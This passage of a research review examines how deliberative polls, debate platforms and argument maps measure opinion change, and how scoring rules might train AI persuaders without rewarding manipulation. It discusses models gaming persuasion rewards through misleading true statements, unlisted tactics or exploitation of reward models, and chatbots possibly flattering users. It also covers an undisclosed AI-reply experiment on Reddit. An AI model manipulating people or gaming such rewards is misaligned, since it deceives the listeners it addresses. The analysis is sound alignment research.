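| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
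| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and these larger shifts partly offset each other, so the overall change was small. Ten months later, less than a third of the shift on immigration remained. After the researchers allowed for changes in the comparison group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy opinions.

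Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public. They think people judge an issue best just after studying it, and later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. This defence is reasonable, and it implies that a considered opinion can fade much as most of the AI persuasion did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. So fading is little evidence that something other than good reasons caused a shift.

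A year later, shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the comparison group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing.

However, the two groups already differed at the start. The comparison group's policy score was about 0.33 points more conservative, and it included fewer graduates. When the researchers used such characteristics to predict participants' votes, they still underestimated support for Biden, mainly among people with scores between 3 and 5. The measured differences therefore don't explain the whole gap, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

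### Good reasons or social pressure

Information alone probably didn't change people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues point out that when earlier polls tested parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems to be necessary, but it exposes people to social influence as well as to arguments. During the weekend in Dallas, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. People may have become more open to the other party's arguments because they liked its members more, or they may have adopted the views of people they liked regardless of the arguments.

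Researchers worry about several kinds of group pressure. Homogenisation means members' opinions become more alike. Polarisation here means a group moves further towards the side it already favoured. Domination means a group moves towards the initial opinions of its more advantaged members, such as men or people with more money or education.

Across 21 deliberative polls in several countries, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5% of cases. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, and towards the views of their advantaged members in 45% to 49%, depending on the type of advantage. If group pressure explained most of the change, each of these patterns should appear in well over half of cases. The average effects were also tiny, even though many individuals changed their opinions substantially. Group pressure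 is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but these figures don't rule out influences that affect a whole event in the same way.

In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) looked directly for the cause of opinion change. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. From April to August, their support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 on a 10-point scale, while support in a comparison group of 729 went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants also became more favourable towards the EU itself, which was not one of the two subjects.

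Sanders tested five explanations for the change in opinion. Participants might have been unusually ready to change their minds, or they might have learned more about the issues. Better discussions might have produced more change, or participants might have conformed to their small group. Finally, the briefing, experts, politicians or informal conversations might have clarified their thinking.

To test the first explanation, Sanders reweighted the participants to match the comparison group more closely in education, gender and interest in politics, but the effect remained. To test the others, he checked whether opinions changed more among, for example, the people who had learned most or found the experts most useful. Of dozens of possible effects, four were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

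Crude measures may explain some of this failure. Participants rated the quality of their own discussions, and a short quiz measured their knowledge. Different arguments may also have persuaded different people, leaving no single pattern to find.

Sanders also suggests that the liberal-minded academics who usually organise these events might influence participants with their outlook, even if they try to be neutral. He proposes testing this by running polls that are identical except for the values the event conveys.

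Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined whether opinion in earlier deliberative polls shifted in a consistent direction. They took 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly and had coders rate the values each expressed. Participants showed no general tendency to move towards liberal statements (a correlation of 0.02), but they moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan ones, which favour cooperation across borders (0.21). They had no data on statements where opinion stayed the same, so they couldn't tell how common such shifts are.

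A shift toward cosmopolitan views could come from the organisers, or from asking people to listen to others unlike themselves. Whether someone calls the shift progress or bias may depend on whether they already hold cosmopolitan or nationalist values, and the poll's results can't show who is right on a moral question.

### Who changes places with whom

An average can hide different kinds of change. Suppose four people rate paying kidney donors from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and then discuss it. The table shows two possible outcomes:

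| Person | Before | Everyone moves inward | Opinions mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Dan | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Both outcomes consist of the ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same average and spread. But in the first, everyone just becomes more moderate, while in the second, Ana becomes a supporter and Cara becomes an opponent.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, separate these cases with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after:

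rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Four people make six pairs, and the correlation is lower when more of those pairs change order. When everyone moves inward, all six pairs keep their order and the correlation is 6/6 = 1. When opinions mix, Ana overtakes Ben and Cara while the other four pairs keep their order, so the correlation is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

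The researchers applied this to two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on AI chatbots, had 1,529 in four. On the typical question, the correlation was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the comparison group in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. Participants reshuffled more than the comparison group on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

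Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than just moving together. The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.296 means that about 65% of pairs kept their order, compared with about 62% for a correlation of 0.248. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without any deliberation, when people answered the same question twice. Careless or uncertain answers also lower the correlation, so a low value doesn't prove that anyone thought harder.

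Changes in the spread of opinion are better evidence against simple conformity. In 2022, the comparison group's answers moved closer together on 69 of 71 questions. But the participants' answers moved further apart on 39% of them, which would be surprising if discussion mainly pushed people to agree.

The researchers used a 2021 poll with 617 participants in 116 groups to find out which features of a discussion were associated with changes of mind. They had language models rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts. The models scored each statement from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), and from 1 to 5 on how well the speaker justified it and on how new it was to the discussion.

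Groups that expressed more support for a proposal shifted further towards it, especially when members justified what they said. If J is the amount by which a group's average justification score exceeds the overall average, the estimate is:

extra shift for each point of expressed support = 1.60 + 0.47 × J

If one group's statements average 1 for support, which is neutral, and another's average 1.5, the second group's opinion should shift about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a 10-point scale, given average justification. If both groups' justification scores are a full point above average, the difference grows to about 1.04 points. Whether the arguments were new made no detectable difference.

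A similar pattern appeared among people who said nothing about a proposal, so it isn't due only to people speaking up for opinions they had newly adopted. But the data are observational, and this poll had no comparison group. Everyone, including the silent members, had read the same briefing, which might have changed both what some people said and what others thought.

The models gave high justification scores to statements that included examples or anecdotes, whether or not these supported the conclusion. A moving story about one kidney seller could score well even if the seller's experience was unusual. The result may therefore show that people respond to good reasons, or that they respond to vivid stories, especially when most of the group is on the same side.

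### Comparing AI conversations with polls

If the polls show what people think after good deliberation, an AI that moves people in the same direction might be a good influence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) built a test on this idea in *DeliberationBench*. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room and the American part of Meta's chatbot poll. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

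About three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. They encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and gave them an opening message they could edit. Participants who discussed the proposals did so for ten minutes on average, and about 44% of them said their views had changed.

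The researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. The two shifts were positively correlated for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for those on American politics (p = 0.02). There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so the correlation probably came from discussing the proposals, and not just from using a chatbot or answering twice. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

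But the AI conversations didn't narrow the average gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the original polls, the gap had fallen by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be due to chance.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose Republicans rate a proposal at 7 and Democrats at 3, with equal numbers of each. In a deliberative poll, Republicans move to 5 and Democrats stay at 3, so the average falls from 5 to 4 and the gap from 4 to 2. In AI conversations, both parties move down by 1, so the average again falls to 4 but the gap stays at 4. Someone who measured only the average could not distinguish the two processes.

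Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear. A simpler possibility is that people talking alone to a chatbot never met anyone from the other party. The polls also lasted much longer than ten minutes.

The spread of opinion also rose slightly after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen in the polls. However, the increase did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel.

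### Why the polls should not become a training target

Hewitt and colleagues present DeliberationBench as a way to monitor models and advise against training models to match it. One reason is that a model rewarded for matching the polls' average shifts could learn which way opinion had moved on each proposal and push people in that direction by any means that worked. The reward would depend only on the outcome, like the prosecutor's in the Old Bailey experiment, except that the past poll would set the direction. The model's persuasion would lack the fair process that justified using the poll as a standard.

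Another reason is that an AI might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. If it mentioned an important fact that the briefing had left out, people's opinions might move in the opposite direction from those in the poll, and a reward for matching the poll would penalise the better conversation.

The polls also have faults. Someone has to decide what goes into the briefing, and no choice is completely neutral. Results also become outdated. For example, the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All the data came from Americans, and other cultures may have different ideas about what makes influence desirable.

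Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference between a model and the polls individually, especially if the model's influence would benefit the company that made it. This is a sensible use of an imperfect standard, because a person can read the conversations and judge whether the model or the poll did better, whereas an automatic reward would penalize the model for every difference.

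### From policy to moral disputes

Much of the debate in deliberative polls is about a policy's effects. Opponents of a $15 minimum wage may want to help poor workers as much as its supporters do, but expect it to eliminate jobs. Learning more about its effect on employment could change their minds without changing their values.

Gastil and colleagues divided their 65 statements by type and found that the tilt toward cosmopolitan values was clearest for statements of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs. The correlation with those values was 0.43 for factual statements, compared with 0.21 for all statements. This is only weak evidence, because they had just 25 factual statements and added the analysis after seeing their first results. If the pattern holds, a poll on kidney sales might change people's factual beliefs more than their values.

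Immigration comes closer to a moral dispute, and it produced some of the largest shifts in America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances without legal status, and their situation came up in the discussions. Support for the policy would fall whether hearing about them taught people what it would do to a family, which is a good reason to reconsider, or made people weigh one sympathetic case too heavily.

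Some proposals in DeliberationBench raise moral questions, such as whether people may use a chatbot to help build a relationship with someone who doesn't know about it. But the main comparison combined these with more practical questions about sources and personalisation, so it doesn't show whether AI conversations follow the polls on moral questions. Hewitt and colleagues also say that the evidence that polls bring opponents together covers only complex policy matters, not symbolic issues tied to people's identities. For many people, abortion is one of those symbolic issues.

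Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 randomly selected members heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended much wider legal access. In a 2018 referendum, about two thirds of voters chose to repeal the constitutional restriction on abortion. The assembly's members voted on a joint recommendation, so it was not a deliberative poll, and the vote isn't evidence of how many members changed their minds. The assembly does show that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate about a divisive moral question and reach a conclusion that most voters then support.

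## What argument platforms and staged debates show

On some online forums and in some staged debates, people compete to change others' minds, whereas participants in a deliberative poll gain nothing by doing so. These competitions ran for years before AI took part, and their records show which arguments succeed when people are rewarded for changing minds.

### What a delta measures

On ChangeMyView, a poster states an opinion and gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters. The poster must hold the opinion, be open to changing it, and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion or ask a clarifying question. When a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a delta and explains why. A program keeps a public ranking of the users with the most deltas.

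Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments* (2016), and several later studies reuse their data. In about 70% of the busier discussions, nobody changed the poster's mind. When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among people using the forum for the first time, so the habits of experienced users don't explain the pattern.

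To study wording, Tan and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same post. The two replies in each pair used similar vocabulary, but only one had won a delta. The longer reply was the winner in about 60% of pairs. Winning replies also had more links, calmer language, and more words that the poster had not used. The researchers found the same three differences after cutting both replies to the same length, but they do not claim that any of these features changed anyone's mind.

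Posters can award the same delta whether they abandon their view, modify it, or only admit that a reply made a good point. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes these three cases.

Some deltas seem to reflect a real change. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) followed about 29,000 posters across 51 political and social forums. Posters who awarded a delta were more likely to join or leave a handful of these forums over the following year, including being roughly 20% more likely to leave a pro-Trump forum. The debate may not have caused this, since people who award deltas may already have been reconsidering their politics.

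Deltas are a poor guide to which side of a moral question has the better arguments, because direct replies aren't allowed to defend the poster's view. If most people who post about kidney sales oppose them, most deltas on the subject will go to arguments in favour of them. An AI trained to win deltas would learn to argue against whatever the person it is talking to believes.

### Concession, trust and evidence

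In a companion paper with almost the same title, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View*, the researchers ask which strategies win deltas. They used 3,051 discussions from the data that Tan and colleagues had collected. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply, and a regression estimated how each strategy related to the chance of a delta:

| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
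|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

A positive number means replies using the strategy did better. The numbers don't convert into simple odds, because the regression also lets each strategy's effect vary with how likely a delta already seemed.

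In one discussion, the poster preferred a well-paid but unpleasant job to an enjoyable one that paid less. An unsuccessful reply began by describing "the problem with that line of thinking". The successful reply agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that after that, enjoying the work matters more. This reply was both friendlier and better argued, so the example can't show whether its tone or its argument won the delta.

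Freeborn and colleagues think concession works by aligning people's background assumptions. People judge new evidence in light of these assumptions, such as whether its source is reliable, so two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If they first agree on the assumptions, the evidence should bring them closer together.

Suppose a woman who opposes paying kidney donors hears from a supporter that most sellers in a survey had no regrets. She would be 80% confident that payment is acceptable if she knew that the supporter was reporting the survey fairly, and 20% confident if she knew that he wasn't. Her confidence then depends on her trust in him:

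confidence = 0.8 × trust + 0.2 × (1 − trust)

With trust at 0.3: 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

With trust at 0.7: 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

If he concedes that poverty puts pressure on sellers, and this raises her trust from 0.3 to 0.7, her confidence rises by 0.24. On the alignment reading, the concession removed a barrier that kept her from taking good evidence seriously. Kumar and May defended moral argument similarly, holding that reasoning depends on trust.

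However, she would shift by the same 0.24 if he had invented the survey. This supports the other reading, that charm changes minds and a persuader who has learned to sound fair will be believed whether or not he is fair.

The formal argument for alignment also has a gap. When a speaker concedes a point, his beliefs move closer to the listener's, but she awards a delta only if her own view changes. To earn a delta, the concession must therefore change something in her mind too, most likely her trust in the speaker.

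Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish the alignment explanation. They have not yet controlled for reply length or topic, so people may concede more often on topics where minds change easily. The researchers doubt that politeness explains the pattern, because appeals to credibility didn't help. But listing one's credentials isn't especially polite, so that result is only weak evidence against the politeness explanation.

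The labels are also uncertain. The researchers looked through 200 replies and thought the concession and challenge labels were mostly reasonable, and the empathy labels less so. They had not finished a formal check with several human annotators.

Labelling concessions by hand gave a different result. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, used the paired replies from the same collection. They counted a concession only when the writer acknowledged someone else's point before disagreeing, as in "I agree that the quality of the movie matters, but…". An expert found 99 concessions in winning replies and 130 in losing ones. Crowd workers labelled two further samples. Concessions were significantly less common in winning replies in one sample, and about equally common in winning and losing replies in the other.

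Each pair of replies answered the same post, so differences between posters or topics can't explain the result. Musi and colleagues also defined concession more narrowly than Freeborn and colleagues did, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the +0.86 is too uncertain to support a rule that conceding changes minds. Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions are so routine on a forum devoted to civil disagreement that readers stop noticing them.

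The negative result for logic and evidence is even less certain. The language model may have applied that label to any reply that mentioned evidence, even if the reply used it badly. Tan and colleagues found that winning replies had more links. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* reports that the forum's most successful persuaders cited outside evidence more often than equally active users did. They also used more moral reasoning and wrote longer comments.

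The most relevant study on moral questions is *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (Priniski and Horne, 2018). According to a summary by Petruzzellis and colleagues, it found that evidence helped to change minds. People offered evidence more often on social and moral topics, but it was no more helpful there than on other topics.

### AI accounts among the posters

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users award "deltas" to replies that change their views. Their report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers 478 posts. Replies based only on the post earned deltas 17% of the time, compared with 18% for replies tailored to the poster's personal characteristics and about 3% for direct replies from human users.

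That 3% includes careless replies. But the AI's tailored replies would have ranked in the top 2% even among users who had already won at least 30 deltas. A more serious weakness is that the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because someone later deleted them. If posters who kept their view deleted their posts more often, the AI's success rates are too high.

The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the most persuasive through a knockout tournament. A third version of the AI, trained to imitate replies that had won deltas, succeeded only 9% of the time, although the versions used different underlying models, which may explain part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues also got little from training models to imitate persuasive conversations.

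The researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee and read every comment before posting it, but they did not tell the forum's users that AI was writing to them. For the tailored replies, a model inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, points out that users had not given informed consent to this profiling.

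The tailoring made no clear difference to the success rate. The deception may have mattered more, since some posters might have withheld their delta if they had known they were talking to a machine. No comparison group received the same replies with the AI disclosed, so nobody can tell how many deltas depended on the deception. An AI trained on these deltas would have received full reward for all of them, including any that depended on the deception.

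### Votes on an argument map

Users of Kialo, a website for mapping arguments, rate claims instead of reporting whether they changed their minds. Each map starts with a thesis. Users add claims that support or oppose it, then further claims for and against those, forming a tree. They vote on each claim's impact, on a five-step scale from none to very high, and can see the whole line of argument above it as they vote.

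In *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 controversial topics. One argument map discussed the thesis that torturing prisoners is an acceptable way to interrogate them. Users gave mostly very high votes to the objection that it is morally wrong to harm a defenceless person. They gave mostly low votes to a claim supporting that objection, which said that state officials may not harm someone without due process. Users may have found this claim irrelevant there, because due process has little to do with whether the prisoner is defenceless. The same claim could get quite different votes in different parts of a map.

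Votes on a claim tended to follow the votes on the claim above it. Durmus and colleagues trained programs to predict whether users would rate a claim as low, medium or high impact. A program given only the votes on the claim above scored 46.6 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, while one using features of the claim's wording scored 35.4. The best program used the text of the claim and the three before it, and scored 56.0. An AI rewarded for impact votes could therefore increase its reward partly by choosing where to post.

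Users often disagreed about a claim's impact. Of the 15,017 claims with at least five votes, only 29% had more than 60% of their votes on the same step of the scale. Merging the top two steps and the bottom two raised this to 49%. If a trainer used the average vote as a reward, it would often hide real disagreement among users.

Impact votes also do little to show which side should win. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) reports that a claim's votes depended little on whether it supported or opposed the claim above it, and more on how the two claims were logically connected.

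People can give an argument a high vote without changing their minds. Someone who has always opposed torture can give the objection about defenceless people the highest vote without learning anything from it, while someone it persuades may not vote. Both Kialo studies predict votes, so they provide no evidence about whether using a map changes opinions or improves reasoning. To find that out, researchers would need to test people before and after they used a map, and compare them with a group that didn't use one.

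The arguments people rate as persuasive may also differ from those that change their minds. Musi and colleagues ran their automatic concession detector on Yahoo News comments that annotators had labelled as persuasive or not. It found concessions in 49% of the persuasive comments and 33% of the others, although concessions had barely distinguished winning from losing replies on ChangeMyView. The detector made many mistakes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

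### What wins over a live audience

In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied how the winners behaved in 108 Intelligence Squared debates, which are scored by net swing. Each debate opens with prepared speeches, followed by about half an hour of discussion and short closing statements.

The eventual winners took up more of the points that their opponents introduced during the discussion. In a debate about the prospects of millennials, one side called them "digital natives" who understood social media. The winning side replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made millennials digital natives. In a sample of such exchanges, debaters challenged the opponent's point in 26 of the 33 clear cases and supported it in the other seven.

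This is encouraging for supporters of AI debate and contrasts with the poor results for direct challenges on ChangeMyView. The difference may arise because the person being challenged awards the delta on the forum, while in a staged debate the judges are an audience watching someone else be criticized. If so, an AI would learn to be agreeable if it had to persuade its opponent and to attack if it had to persuade onlookers.

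But the effect was modest. A program using data on how much each side had used its own and its opponent's points predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Predictions based only on laughter and applause were right 60% of the time. Audiences may also have rewarded debaters for engaging with the other side even when the debaters' replies were poor.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the strength of arguments from the speakers' style, using 118 debates from the same series. Their program divided each debate into topics and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, it rated the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for the abolitionists. Using style and other features of the language, the program predicted debate outcomes correctly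 66% of the time. Adding the strength of the topics raised this to 74%.

The program learned which topics were strong partly from who won, so "strong" here means likely to win over this kind of audience, whether by giving good reasons or by being upsetting. Better evidence comes from three people who rated the topics of 20 debates without knowing the results. Among the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44% as strong for the winning side and 30% as strong for the losing side. They often disagreed with each other and may have shared the audience's biases, but the result suggests that the winners usually had better material as well as better delivery.

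Winners were also better at changing the subject. When they did, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61% of the time, compared with 54% for losers. Such shifts are a particular problem for moral questions, because a debater in a death penalty debate who keeps returning to the execution of innocents can win without discussing what murderers deserve.

### Lying in the first vote

Scoring by the change in votes gives audience members a reason to misreport their opinions. A person who wants one side to win can pretend to oppose it in the first vote and then vote honestly in the second. That side appears to gain a supporter and the other to lose one, which improves its relative result by two votes. Pretending to be undecided improves it by one.

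A few such votes can reverse a result. In the imagined kidney debate among 200 people, the supporting side won by net swing although most of the audience still opposed payment. Suppose nine of the people who opposed payment throughout had claimed at first to support it:

| First vote | Supporting side | Opposing side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 78 − 60 = +18 | 122 − 120 = +2 | Supporting |
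| Nine opponents lie | 78 − 69 = +9 | 122 − 111 = +11 | Opposing |

In this example, dishonest first votes from fewer than 5% of the audience changed the winner, though nobody changed their mind. Real debates are often close enough for this to matter. In 30% of the debates that Zhang and colleagues studied, the two sides' gains differed by less than 10 percentage points, so 5% of the audience could have reversed the result this way. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues looked for dishonest first votes, so the arithmetic shows that people have an incentive to cast them, but not how often they do.

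People who judge debates about detective stories have little reason to lie like this because they don't care who the culprit is, but people who judge moral debates often care a great deal about the answer. Someone who rates kidney sales at 20 out of 100 could report 60, listen to an AI argue against the sales, and then report 20. The AI would get credit for a 40-point shift even though the person's view never changed.

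## Scoring rules meant to screen out manipulation

Developers could keep scoring arguments by how well they persuade, and add rules that stop manipulation from earning points. Researchers have tested parts of several such rules, mostly on factual, political or shopping questions, and more often to protect listeners than to train models.

Suppose a model argues to one group that paying kidney donors is acceptable (position A), and to a similar group that it is not (position B). The first argument moves its listeners 12 points towards A on a 100-point scale, and the second moves its listeners 9 points towards B. The table shows how five rules might score this pair of arguments. All the numbers are invented.

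| Scoring rule | Shift towards A | Shift towards B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Without A's fabricated claim | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| The same, minus 2 points for B's appeal to guilt | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Without the fabricated claim, two weeks later | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Without the fabricated claim, in whichever camp moved less | 6 | 2 | +4 |

The winner changes with every rule, so a developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could get either answer.

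### Arguing both sides

The simplest repair is to have the same model argue both sides with equal effort and score the difference:

two-sided score = shift towards A − shift towards B = 12 − 9 = +3

If trainers tested only the argument for A, its 12 points would include the effect of anything that helps the model persuade people on any subject, such as its fluency and the listeners' wish to be agreeable. Subtracting the shift from the argument for B removes whatever helps both arguments equally, so a model that could argue equally well for either side would score zero.

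Equal effort means the same instructions, word limit, source material and number of drafts. Even then, some advantages belong to one side. For example, disgust at buying body parts helps only B, so subtraction doesn't remove it from the score. Starting opinions also matter, because the less popular side has more room to gain.

Small differences are also hard to measure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), the belief shifts of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot without any warning had a standard deviation of 25 points. With that much variation, an experiment comparing a single pair of arguments would need about 1,100 listeners per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, and about 9,800 per argument for a difference of 1 point.

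### Removing fabricated claims

Suppose a fact-checker finds that the argument for A cites a survey of kidney sellers that never took place. The trainers delete the citation and test the corrected argument on new listeners, since the first group has already heard the false claim. The argument now moves people 8 points, so the two-sided score falls to 8 − 9 = −1 and B wins.

Costello and colleagues found a similar change in their experiments on conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments gave a clear advantage to the side that was usually right.

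This repair works only to the extent that false claims are what persuade people. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so filtering out false claims might have changed the score very little.

Jones and colleagues tested which tactics predicted a persuader's success in their quiz experiments. When they analysed the tactics together, only flattery and technically true but misleading statements still predicted success. Persuaders misled people without also lying in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, but nothing in those experiments penalised lying. A model that loses points only for false claims would have good reason to switch to misleading true ones.

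### Why fact checks catch less on moral questions

Models can slant an account without inventing or even omitting anything. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to buy a financial product. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording became more favourable. A summary might describe a cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

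To measure slant in the wording, the researchers scored each mention of a fact +1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. The average rose by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model. A rise of 0.20 would result if one mention in five changed from neutral to favourable. The researchers did not test how much this slant influences readers.

Debate judges seldom notice slanted presentation. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, one side presented its evidence to exploit a cognitive bias. Of 194 judges who explained their verdicts in these debates, only 13 alluded to the bias, and eight of them still chose the side exploiting it.

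Emphasis matters even more in moral arguments, because people often agree on the facts but disagree about how important each one is. One speaker describes a kidney seller as an adult making a choice, another as someone too poor to refuse, and both may be accurate. A fact-checker can confirm the seller's age, income and signature, but can't determine which description should carry more weight, because that is what the debate is about.

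A test like JANUS also needs a neutral version for comparison. A balanced summary of costs and benefits is a reasonable standard for a financial product, but people would disagree about whether a neutral account of kidney sales begins with the patient on the waiting list or the seller in debt.

### The model's own opinion

The two-sided score may also measure what the model already believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that models won more often when defending their own opinions on moral and other subjective questions, but this may be because the AI judge shared those opinions.

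Suppose the model in the kidney example opposes payment, and argues 2 points more persuasively for its own opinion. Without that advantage, the argument for B would have moved listeners 7 points instead of 9, and the score would have been +1 instead of −1. If a second model favours payment and has the same advantage, its arguments move listeners 10 points towards A and 7 towards B:

first model: 8 − 9 = −1

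second model: 10 − 7 = +3

average: (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = +1

Averaging the two cancels the effect if the models have equal advantages and opposite opinions. But models from different developers often agree. In Carro and colleagues' scenarios where keeping a promise meant breaking the law, all four models consistently put the law first, so averaging their scores would have preserved that opinion.

Developers could instruct a model to hold the opposite opinion, but it might then argue as if playing a role. A model may also favour a position because the arguments for it are better, in which case removing the advantage would remove what trainers hoped to measure. Without an answer key, they can't tell how much of the 2 points to subtract.

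### Penalising listed tactics

Trainers could also write a list of forbidden tactics and deduct points for each one a model uses. Wei and colleagues used this reward for their AI prosecutor:

reward = belief shift + small formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of listed tactics used

The juror's belief in guilt ranged from 0 to 1, so a tactic that the auditor model caught was worth using only if it raised that belief by more than 0.3. The penalty applied once per trial to each kind of tactic, so after inventing one witness, the prosecutor could invent a second without further penalty. Even so, the penalties cut violations by more than half.

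The auditor could check the prosecutor's claims against a complete list of evidence. Identifying manipulative tactics from a conversation alone is harder. When two researchers on Smith and colleagues' team labelled the manipulative tactics and hidden aims in 100 chatbot replies, their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Jones and colleagues' reviewers also agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category.

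On moral questions, people may disagree about whether a tactic is manipulative. The argument for B includes the claim that patients who buy kidneys benefit from other people's desperation. If trainers class this as an appeal to guilt and deduct 2 points, the score changes from −1 to +1 and A wins. But opponents of payment would say that listeners feel guilty because they have understood a good moral reason. Trainers who put the appeal on the list are therefore taking a side in the debate.

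A list also covers only the tactics its writers thought of, and penalties give a model a reason to look for others.

### Waiting before scoring

Measuring opinion again after some weeks filters out politeness and momentary enthusiasm. In the example, 3 points of the 8-point shift towards A remain after two weeks, compared with 5 points of the 9-point shift towards B, so B wins. B's reasons may have been better, or its picture of a desperate seller may have been easier to remember. The lasting shift doesn't show which explanation is right, since chatbots arguing from duties and chatbots arguing from consequences both produced shifts that lasted for two weeks.

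Delay also slows training. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor for 100 steps, and waiting two weeks for results after each step would have taken nearly four years. Trainers could instead build a model that predicts the lasting shift and reward the persuader for high predictions, but the persuader could then learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Telling listeners how the model persuaded them

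Under another rule, evaluators would tell listeners afterwards what the model was trying to achieve and how, ask for their opinion again, and count only the change the listeners still endorse. This should remove influence that depends on concealment.

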